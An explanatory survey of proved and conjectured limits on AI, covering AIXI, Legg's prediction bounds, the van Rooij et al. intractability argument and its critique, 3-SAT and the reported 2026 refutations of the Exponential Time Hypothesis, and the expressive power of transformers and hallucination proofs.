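*aₖ* = arg max Σ … max Σ (*rₖ* + … + *rₘ*) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*))

The last sum covers every program *q* that, given the actions *a₁* to *aₘ*, returns exactly the observations and rewards *o₁r₁* to *oₘrₘ*. These programs are the possible worlds that fit what has happened, and shorter ones again have more weight. The other sums cover what the world may return in each cycle from *k* to *m*, and each "max" selects the best action in response. "Arg max" means the action that gives the maximum. AIXI takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected total reward.

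In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter turned the same weighting into a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward that an agent π can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ. The score is a weighted average over all environments, so the no-free-lunch theorem does not make all agents equal. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, place this kind of "Universal AI" at the far end of a continuum, beyond human-level AGI.

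The value of this optimality depends on the choice of universal computer, which determines which programs are short. The choice matters little for Solomonoff's predictor, because switching computers changes the bound on mistakes only by a fixed amount, but it can be decisive for an agent. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter described computers on which the simplest world is one where any departure from a fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the routine and never learns whether departing from it would really have that result. They concluded that the Legg-Hutter score is subjective and that AIXI is optimal only relative to the chosen computer.

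AIXI is also further from being computable than M. Leike and Hutter showed that no procedure settles on AIXI's exact choices, even in the limit. One difficulty is that when two actions are equally good, the order of their approximated values can keep changing forever. An agent that accepts a small, fixed loss of expected reward avoids this problem, but there is still no signal when its approximations have settled. Hutter also designed a version that considers only policies of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle. It is computable but needs about *t* × 2^*l* steps per cycle, which is infeasible even for *l* = 1,000.

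### Powerful predictors are complex

Legg proved in 2006, in "Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?", that no short, elegant program does almost as well as Solomonoff's predictor.

A predictor, in his sense, is a program that reads the bits so far and always outputs a guess for the next one. It can learn a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

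For any predictor P, we can construct a sequence that P always gets wrong by making each bit the opposite of P's prediction. A program for this sequence needs only P and a few extra lines, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than P. If P can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this sequence must have complexity above *n*, so P's complexity must be at least about *n*. Legg also showed that for every *n*, there is a predictor of complexity only slightly above *n* that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*.

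His other result is that nobody can prove how powerful a very powerful predictor is. Suppose a formal system that proves only true statements of this kind proved, for *n* = 1 billion, that some particular predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n*. A short program could then go through the system's proofs in order, stop at the first one with such a conclusion, and output the predictor it names. The program needs only the system's rules and *n*, which takes 30 bits to write. Unless the rules are enormously long, the program would describe the predictor in far fewer than a billion bits, which the first result rules out. So the system has no such proof, although predictors this powerful exist.

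Legg's bound applies to the finished predictor, so the training code can be short if the system absorbs complexity from its data. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 16 trillion bits, so the bound leaves room for very complex patterns. The bound also applies only to predictors that must learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity. People, too, would fail to predict a sequence made by writing down the opposite of each of their guesses. Researchers can still test a predictor without a proof.

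### A proof that human behaviour is unlearnable?

A system can be human-like without learning every computable pattern. But *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that even learning human behaviour from data is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The data are pairs (*s*, *b*) of a situation and something a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. They come without errors from a distribution D, and the engineer can use any learning method, present or future. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, within a given limit on length, such that

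Pr[A(*s*) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(*n*)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of those a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the length of the situation's description. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of a random choice. If 8 of 1,024 behaviours are human-like in each situation, a random choice succeeds about 0.8% of the time, and A has to do only slightly better. The method may fail most of the time, as long as the chance of finding such a program is not negligible. This chance and the margin ε(*n*) may both shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

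The proof links this task to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives samples (*x*, *y*), in which *x* is a string of *n* bits and *y* is a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either an efficient program of at most *k* bits always gives the right *y*, or no program of at most *k* bits does better than 50% by more than a negligible amount. The problem is to tell which. Shuichi Hirahara published a proof in 2022 from which it follows that this is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then reason as follows:

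1. Suppose that a fast method for AI-by-Learning exists.
2. Run it on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating *x* as the situation and *y* as the behaviour, with *k* as the limit on length.
3. Test the resulting program on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

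Suppose there were a fast method for AI-by-Learning. If a perfect program exists, the method will sooner or later find one that beats chance. If no short program beats chance, the method cannot find one. Checking whether it finds one would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly and with high probability. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning.

Like most results of this kind, the theorem relies on unproved assumptions, such as that P and NP differ. OpenAI's new 3-SAT method would not contradict these assumptions even if reviewers confirm that it works, because its running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

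Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that engineers may succeed for trivially simple situations, but would need astronomical amounts of time and data at human-level complexity. They say any system built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however well it does on tests. They also apply this conclusion to single capacities such as language, reasoning and perception. They argue that learning the parts of a mind separately would not help, because if learning the parts and joining them were both fast, learning the whole would be fast too. In their view, nobody can therefore claim that AGI is inevitable, since that would require a tractable method for building it.

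### Human behaviour or any behaviour

Guerzhoy objects that the meaning of D changes during the proof. The method supposed in step 1 learns from human behaviour, but in step 2 it receives samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe as having no special connection to human cognition. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on these samples, in which case there would be no contradiction.

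The proof works only if the method must learn from every distribution that a fast program can sample from. Guerzhoy reports that the appendix requires this. The theorem then shows only that some efficiently computable functions are not efficiently learnable, which computer scientists have known in outline since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work.

Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Replacing "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" throughout leaves the mathematics unchanged, and the proof then seems to show that no machine can learn to classify these photographs, though machines have done so since 2012. He also points out that the same proof would cover learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which a program can learn for images of any size. This second example is needed because intractability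 concerns what happens as problems grow, and ImageNet is a single collection of limited size.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe their theorem as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and a very low target. Guerzhoy replies that these choices make the task easier, but that requiring the method to cope with distributions unlike any human behaviour may make it harder. He notes van Rooij's point that D is not completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to sample from it. But this condition still allows, for example, distributions full of ungrammatical strings that people would hardly ever produce.

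A better defence is that people can carry out any algorithm with pencil and paper, so human behaviour may include patterns that are as hard to learn as any other. A person could encrypt messages by hand with a secret key, and nobody could learn to predict the result from the messages alone. Guerzhoy answers that this failure is not interesting, because no other person could predict the result either and matching people does not require it. The pattern may become easier to learn if the data include the person's intermediate steps. The algorithms that people do carry out by hand may also be similar to ones whose code is already in the training data. Repairing the proof would require finding a part of human behaviour that is worth learning but cannot be learned.

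The theorem's low target also raises a problem for the claim about language. A language model chooses each next word, or piece of a word, from tens of thousands of options, and it very often makes a choice that a person might have made, which is far better than chance. This does not refute the theorem, which concerns growth without limit and all of D, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that today's systems miss even this target.

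Van Rooij and Guest have kept to their conclusion, again describing AI systems as decoys in a 2026 article on combining psychology with AI. In Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*, van Rooij warns researchers not to rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code".

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human behaviour, and it remains possible that nobody will ever find the right inductive bias. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) finds that many other arguments against language models depend on the same open question. For instance, critics argue that these models lack an internal model of the world. A neural network could probably contain one, because sufficiently large networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the critics need to show that a network could not learn one from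 a feasible amount of text.

Guerzhoy also offers a reason to doubt that an intractability proof will ever settle the matter. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened. He finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in such an event. One can also deny that producing human-level minds is intractable. Evolution had to solve only one case, not every case that a fast program could generate, so its success is compatible with the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues. That success gives no estimate of the computation required, however, and evolution took billions of years.

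## Problems that are solvable in principle but take too long

Computer scientists call a problem intractable when its worst cases take too long to solve, but those cases may look nothing like the ones people need to solve. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can each be set to true or false so that every clause is true. Each clause joins up to three variables or their negations with "or". For instance, the clause (*a* or *b* or not *c*) is false only when *a* and *b* are false and *c* is true.

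3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each an "or" of three variables or their negations. Trying every assignment always gives the answer, but 1,000 variables have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments, or about 10³⁰¹. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that a polynomial-time program can translate any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time, into a problem of this kind. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore also solve the travelling salesman problem and thousands of others in polynomial time. If NP differs from P, the class of problems that can be solved in polynomial time, no such method exists, and even a superintelligence could not find one.

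But this would mean only that every method that always gives the right answer is slow on some formulas. An engineer could not learn from it which formulas those are, or whether one will ever come up.

### Why solvers can handle huge formulas

Chip designers routinely run programs called SAT solvers on formulas with millions of variables, for example to check that two versions of a circuit always give the same output. A solver does not go through the assignments one by one. It makes guesses, works out what follows and learns from contradictions:

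1. The solver guesses that *a* is true and then that *b* is true.
2. The clause (not *a* or not *b* or *c*) now forces *c* to be true.
3. The clause (not *a* or not *b* or not *c*) forces *c* to be false, which is a contradiction.
4. The solver adds the new clause (not *a* or not *b*) and goes back to change a guess.

The new clause rules out a quarter of all assignments, however many other variables there are. Researchers cannot fully explain why this works so well on industrial formulas. One reason seems to be that most parts of a circuit interact with only a few others, so a contradiction often involves few variables.

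In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to answer the old question of whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² are all the same colour. The formula for the numbers up to 7,825 has one variable per number, and every clause has three parts. A method that took 1.3ⁿ steps for *n* variables would need about 10⁸⁹² steps, but they used the solver to prove in about two days, on 800 processor cores, that no such colouring exists.

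Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Formulas with randomly chosen clauses have no structure for a solver to use, and they are hardest at around 4.3 clauses per variable. Some of these formulas have fewer than 1,000 variables but still take too long for any solver that has to prove its answer.

### Settling for less

Many tasks do not need a perfect assignment. A clause with three different variables fails for only one of the eight combinations of their values, so a random assignment satisfies seven eighths (87.5%) of such clauses on average. Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to satisfy even 88% of the clauses in every satisfiable formula of this kind.

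Another way to avoid the bound is to restrict the problem. If every clause has at most two parts, a program can decide whether the formula can be satisfied in time proportional to the formula's length. Counting the satisfying assignments is still hard, so whether a restriction helps depends on the question being asked.

One can also use a heuristic, a method that usually works but has no guarantee. A simple one for 3-SAT starts from a random assignment, then repeatedly picks a false clause and flips one of its variables. It often finds a satisfying assignment quickly, but when it fails, the user does not know whether one exists.

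### Planning and perfect play

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In its standard form, where a list of true-or-false facts describes the situation and each action changes some of them, planning is at least as hard as 3-SAT, and most specialists believe it is harder. The plan itself may be too long to write down. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 64 discs takes at least 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, about 18 billion billion, however intelligent the planner is. But a few lines of code can describe the same plan, so a planner that is allowed to answer with a rule instead of a list avoids this difficulty.

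Perfect play in games is harder still. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that for chess on boards of any size, deciding whether a player can force a win takes exponential time in the worst case. This is true whether or not P equals NP. The theorem does not limit ordinary chess, because its board has a fixed size. An AI system can also win without playing perfectly if it plays better than its opponent, and chess programs have beaten the best human players this way for decades.

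### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even if P and NP differ, there could still be a method for 3-SAT that is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that there is none. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) defines it, is the claim that the following is true for some fixed number *c* above zero:

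*No deterministic algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula within* 2^(*cn*) · *L*^O(1) *steps.*

Here *n* is the number of variables and *L* is the length of the formula. *L*^O(1) means some fixed power of *L*. A deterministic algorithm makes no random choices.

Uwe Schöning proved in 1999 that the flipping method above, with enough fresh starts, needs only about (4/3)ⁿ steps, far fewer than the 2ⁿ needed to try every assignment. Later methods that also make random choices reduced this to roughly 1.3ⁿ, or 2^(0.38*n*). If ETH is true, the constant in the exponent, now about 0.38, cannot fall below some limit greater than zero.

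| Growth | Steps for 1,000 variables | Time at 10¹⁸ steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 10³⁰¹ | 10²⁷⁵ years |
| 1.3ⁿ | 10¹¹⁴ | 10⁸⁸ years |
| 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) | 10³⁰ | 50,000 years |
| 2^√*n* | 3 billion | a few billionths of a second |

The bound 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) is only an example of growth slower than any exponential, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not claimed it. A million computers of this speed could finish 10³⁰ steps in a few weeks, but 10¹¹⁴ steps will always be out of reach.

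ETH describes how the required time grows with the size of the formula, but it sets no minimum time for a formula of a particular size. It would be true even if *c* were 0.0001, and 2^(0.0001 × 1,000) is only about 1.07. People who cited ETH to argue that a task would always take too long also needed an estimate of *c*, and nobody had proved one.

### The claims of October 2026

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had refuted the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the same running time for both methods:

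2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)

Both methods count a formula's satisfying assignments, which also settles whether there are any. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any positive constant *c*, and ETH is then false. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. For 1,000 variables, with logarithms to base 2 and the constant factor hidden by the O set to 1, the exponent is about 1,050, compared with 1,000 for trying every assignment.

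The reason lies in how Anthropic's method works, which *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes in detail. The method turns the formula into a network in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits, and each node has a table with a number for every combination of its strings. Multiplying the matching numbers from the tables for each choice of all the strings, then adding the products, gives the count. To avoid going through every choice, the method rewrites the condition that two nodes agree on their string as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs. It merges groups of nodes for each term and repeats the procedure on the merged network.

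Each level of this procedure divides the exponent by about 1.4 but squares the number of nodes. Seven levels would divide the exponent by about 11, but even starting from 2 nodes, they would produce 2¹²⁸ nodes.

Majdoddin calculates when the method would overtake the best earlier methods. In the most favourable case, with as many clauses as variables and several improvements to the method, it does so at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. For 3-SAT formulas in general, the estimate is 2^(8.6 billion) variables. OpenAI's main method is no better than exhaustive search below 2^(10.9 billion) variables. Majdoddin wrote this preprint with Anthropic's Claude models, but two other researchers obtained matching values for parts of the calculation. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* puts the break-even point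 with exhaustive search at only 10 million variables, citing an unnamed analysis. That figure is very hard to reconcile with the others.

Majdoddin also proves, in a simplified model of the running time, that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's method gains anything for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Better engineering will therefore not close the gap, but a different kind of algorithm might.

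### Are the proofs correct?

According to GeekWeek, the two models both reached their proofs on 16 October, and both companies had them checked in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean, the kernel, checks each step against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Root.cz reports that the running time confirmed by OpenAI's Lean version is slightly weaker than the one in the written paper but still refutes ETH. People still have to check that the definitions in the code, such as those of 3-SAT and running time, mean what they should.

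Ryan Williams of MIT, who is helping Impagliazzo and Paturi organise the independent review, had doubted the hypothesis for years and told AFP that he "felt vindicated". GeekWeek reports that researchers plan a full write-up for human readers and an online conference before the end of 2026. Williams and others have criticised OpenAI's part in choosing the people responsible for the proof. He would have preferred a group of academics to choose them.

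*Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) described the matter as open on 7 November, and the review appears not to have published a verdict by the end of that month. Specialists still describe the results differently. Brunner and colleagues write that ETH "is false", Genewein and colleagues refer to "candidate refutations", and *Single-Exponential FPT Algorithms for Minimum Bisection and Matching Cut* (2026) uses the phrase "If either claim is correct".

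In late November Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted another proof, which *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes as simpler. It is 18 pages long and self-contained, so specialists can check it without relying on either company's paper. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively but credit themselves with the main ideas. Two machine-checked proofs and this short, human-readable one now make it very likely that ETH is false.

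### Results that depended on the hypothesis

Hundreds of papers use ETH to show that other problems are hard. NDTV, citing WIRED, reports that the computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov thinks around 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need another look. Brunner and colleagues are less worried and propose replacing ETH with the older Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. They prove that SH is true exactly when, for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(*n*^(1−ε))) time. SH rules out a running time of 2^√*n*, for example, but not the one that OpenAI and Anthropic claim.

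Most of the old arguments work with SH after a small change. One example is the travelling salesman problem for points on a flat map. A fast program can turn a formula with *s* variables and clauses into a map with about *s*² points. If some method solved maps of *N* points in 2^(*N*^0.4) steps, it would solve the formula in about 2^(*s*^0.8) steps, which is impossible if SH is true. This result is weaker than the one from ETH, which rules out any exponent that grows more slowly than √*N*. SH rules out *N*^0.4 or *N*^0.49, but not √*N* divided by a logarithm.

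Other results have been reversed. In Cluster Editing, the task is to add or remove at most *k* links so that a network splits into separate groups, with every member of a group linked to every other. Yixin Cao and Jianer Chen conjectured that some method could solve this in time subexponential in *k*, but other researchers used ETH to show that none could. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) now derives such a method from the new 3-SAT algorithms.

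The gains do not extend to every problem. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), there is no known subexponential method for several problems in which the chosen points of a network must all be connected. The natural translation of that condition into a formula uses about *n* log *n* variables, and the extra log *n* factor cancels the saving.

### Encryption

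Encryption depends on problems that are hard for nearly every key, not just in the worst case. People choose keys at random, so a cipher is useless if only a few rare keys are hard to find. This is a stronger requirement than P and NP being different, and nobody has proved that any practical cipher meets it.

If common ciphers are as secure as they seem, even a superintelligence couldn't break them in practice. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried 10¹⁸ of them a second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all. An attacker could express the search for a key as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula would have thousands or millions of variables, too many for the October methods to help.

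A practical subexponential attack would not necessarily end encryption either. RSA, a widely used system, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and mathematicians have known subexponential factoring methods for decades. Engineers responded by lengthening RSA keys, which now usually have at least 2,048 bits. Impagliazzo told AFP that the present result does not threaten security, but that future extensions might require stronger encryption.

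The one-time pad is a provably unbreakable cipher. Its key is random, as long as the message and never reused. An intercepted five-letter text could stand for any five-letter message, depending on the key, and all keys are equally likely. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the text therefore gives an attacker no information beyond the message's length. The pad is impractical for most purposes because both sides need a fresh key for every message.

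Encryption does not protect a computer with faulty software. An attacker with enough control over the machine can read messages before it encrypts them. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that could give a local user extra privileges.

### Proved limits and conjectured limits

The evidence for ETH was largely that skilled people had failed for decades to find a faster method. Such evidence is weaker now that AI systems have joined the search. Specialists had conjectured that 3SUM, the problem of whether any three of *n* given whole numbers add up to zero, takes essentially *n*² steps. That conjecture was also refuted the same month. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, reports that Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams have solved 3SUM in about *n*^1.9992 steps.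 This saves only about 1% of the work for a million numbers, but any constant reduction in the exponent is enough to refute the conjecture.

No new algorithm can overturn the limits on the halting problem or on perfect play in generalised chess, because their proofs don't depend on unproved assumptions. The October methods also leave open whether P equals NP. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would remove the support for every limit that assumes P and NP differ, including the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues about learning human behaviour.

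A proof that P and NP differ is a long way off. One approach is to show that some problem in NP needs very large circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates like those in processors. Chukhin notes that nobody has yet shown that any problem in NP needs circuits that grow faster than in proportion to the size of the input. Strong results exist only for restricted machines, such as circuits with a fixed number of layers. Chukhin proves that, for some problems, exhaustive search is close to the best these machines can do.

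## Proven limits of the transformer and of error-free answers

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, works much like a circuit with a fixed number of layers. Mathematicians can therefore prove that it has limits that machines in general do not. Engineers can get around such limits by changing how they use the transformer.

### One pass through a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers that also encodes its position. These lists go through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention gives every token a weighted average of information from other tokens, and the weights depend on how well the tokens match. A small network then transforms each result separately. After the last layer, the numbers at the final position determine the next token.

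Within a layer, the computer can process all positions at the same time. A longer text adds work to each layer but doesn't add layers, so an 80-layer model goes through 80 stages whether its input has ten tokens or a million. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that this makes transformers comparable to circuits of bounded depth, where depth is the longest path from an input to the output.

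The relevant class, TC⁰, contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Each gate can take any number of inputs and test whether at least *k* of them are on, so a single gate can check whether most of a million inputs are on. These circuits can multiply and sort numbers.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its internal numbers have at most about log *n* bits for an input of *n* tokens. For a million tokens, 20 bits are enough to number every position but far too few to pack the whole text into one number. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits, so the assumption is fairly realistic. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far higher precision than anyone could use in practice.

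### A task that seems to need more stages

A ball is under one of five cups, and the task is to say where it ends up after a list of swaps, such as "swap cups 2 and 5". A result David Barrington proved in the 1980s implies that this task is as hard as any in NC¹, a class whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. Most specialists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. If it is, no transformer can solve the task in one pass for lists of every length.

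Merrill and Sabharwal stress that their bounds apply only to large enough inputs. One can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes only ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. If each round took two layers, an 80-layer transformer could handle a list of about a trillion swaps. Training might not find the right settings for this, but the theorem does not rule them out.

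Most of the limits on a single pass also rest on unproved conjectures:

| Task | Assumption needed to put it beyond one pass |
|---|---|
| Following swaps of five cups | TC⁰ differs from NC¹ |
| Deciding whether a given grammar can produce a given string | TC⁰ differs from P |
| 3-SAT | TC⁰ differs from NP |
| Computing the permanent of a table of numbers | None |

The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products. Each product multiplies one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and the sum covers every possible choice. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent is outside a strict version of TC⁰, in which a very simple program must be able to describe the circuits. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) places transformers inside that strict version. Together,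 the two results prove that transformers cannot compute the permanent, without relying on any unproven assumption about complexity classes.

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Developers need that parallelism to train models on huge amounts of text, so replacing the transformer may not help much.

### Writing out the steps

The 2022 bound does not apply to a model that, like a chatbot, adds each new token to its input and runs again. Researchers call the text that such a model writes before an answer a chain of thought. In the cups task, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap. Each pass then only has to find the previous position and the next swap, however long the list is.

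Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of *n* tokens:

- With about log *n* intermediate tokens, or ten for an input of 1,000, a transformer gains little. It can still solve only problems that need very little memory.
- With a number of tokens proportional to *n*, it can follow the cups and simulate any other machine with a fixed number of states.
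- With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, using one token for each step. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction in which the head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the moves so far to get the head's position, then looks for the latest earlier token that records a write at that position. Attention computes averages rather than sums, so it gives the position divided by the number of tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore convert these fractions into vectors that match if and only if the positions are equal.

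Their construction idealises the transformer slightly. For instance, attention must be able to ignore all but the best-matching tokens, and precision must grow with log *n*. The equivalence with P does not depend on any conjecture, but nobody has proved that TC⁰ differs from P, or therefore that polynomially many steps let a transformer solve more problems. Unlimited steps certainly would, because a transformer could then work out perfect play in generalised chess, a problem outside P. These results do not show that training will produce a model that uses its steps well, and Merrill and Sabharwal expect that running a large model a polynomial number of times will often take too much computing power.

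### Unlimited memory

A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out every algorithm when given enough time and memory. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proved this for transformers, but only if their internal numbers can have any number of digits. The paper also shows that its transformers are not Turing-complete if the number of digits is fixed. According to *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), another early proof stores the Turing machine's tape, which is its memory, in the digits of internal numbers, so the number of digits has to grow with the memory used.

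Later proofs come closer to real models. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the result for the way real models weight tokens, whereas earlier proofs relied on an idealised version. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) shows that fixed precision and a fixed number of parameters are enough if the context window, the stretch of text a model can process at once, is long enough. The proof treats the window as a queue. The transformer takes symbols from one end and adds new ones at the other, so the tape of the simulated machine keeps passing through. The window must therefore grow with the memory a task needs, but not with the number of steps. A billion steps on 10,000 cells of tape would need a window of roughly 10,000 symbols.

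*Position* (2026) objects that such proofs let the window or the precision grow with the task, whereas a deployed model has a fixed size. This is correct, and a model with a fixed window and fixed precision is strictly weaker than a Turing machine. However, the same is true of every laptop, and a million-token window, like a laptop's memory, has so many possible contents that its finite size alone doesn't matter. In practice, more depends on whether the surrounding software can save notes outside the window and retrieve them when the task requires them.

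### "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, draw a far stronger conclusion from the number of operations in a single pass. They put this number at about *N*²·*d* for *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, whatever the question is. One small Llama model, for example, used exactly 109,243,372,873 operations for any input of 17 tokens. They argue that a model cannot correctly complete a task that needs more operations than one pass provides. According to their theorem, a language model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task of complexity *n*³ or higher, where *n* is smaller than *N*. They add that one agent therefore cannot reliably check another's work on such tasks.

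The paper's proof cites the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that a machine given enough extra time can solve *some* problems that it could not solve before. The theorem does not show that any particular task is one of them, and the paper's examples are doubtful.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes *n*³ multiplications. The prompt has to contain both tables, so its length *N* is at least 2*n*². For *n* = 100, the task takes a million multiplications, while *N*² is at least 400 million. By Sikka and Sikka's own formula, a single pass therefore performs more operations than the task requires.

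Another example is listing every string of length *k*. The list grows exponentially with *k*, but the model makes a new pass for every token, so the available computation grows too. They also claim that a model cannot work out how many such strings there are, but for an alphabet of two symbols the answer is 2^*k*.

They also say that confirming a route through 20 cities is the shortest means comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others. This is true only if the checker may not use a better method. A method from 1962 needs about 20² × 2²⁰ steps, or 420 million.

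The main problem is that *N*²·*d* is roughly the amount of computation available for one token, not for a whole answer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering makes 10,000 passes. Sikka and Sikka doubt that this helps, partly because each pass has the same limit. But Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shows that a long computation can consist of steps small enough for one pass each. Sikka and Sikka's other reason, that models may not have enough tokens for all the steps, has some merit. No model could write out every move for 64 discs in the Tower of Hanoi, and they cite experiments in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of that puzzle. However, the token budget is limited by cost and can grow.

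External tools weaken the argument further. A model can write a ten-line program that multiplies large tables and run it on an ordinary processor. The number of tokens then depends on the program's length, not its running time. An agent can also check another agent's work by running a program. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one, and mention composite systems as a remedy. Intractable problems remain hard with tools, but they are just as hard for any other machine.

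### A diagonal proof that models must err

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim to prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucinations. Their argument uses the diagonal method behind Turing's halting proof.

They assume a function *f* that gives the one correct answer to every possible question, and they count any other answer as a hallucination. A model is any program that always produces an answer. The proof then goes as follows:

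1. Make a list of models *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, with each stage of a model's training as a separate entry. The list could contain every program that runs in polynomial time, which covers all of today's models.
2. Number all possible questions *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on.
3. Define *f*(*sᵢ*) as some answer that differs from the one *hᵢ* gives to *sᵢ*.

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. If *f*(*sᵢ*) instead differs from the answers of all the models up to *hᵢ*, each model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

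The proof defines the "truth", *f*, so that it differs from the models' answers. By that method, a pocket calculator that adds perfectly would also count as hallucinating if someone defined the correct answer as the sum plus one. Xu and colleagues therefore prove that no model is right under every conceivable definition of truth, which is close in spirit to the no-free-lunch theorem. They argue that the result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one. But it would apply only if the questions people ask had answers like those of *f*, and the proof gives no reason to think they do.

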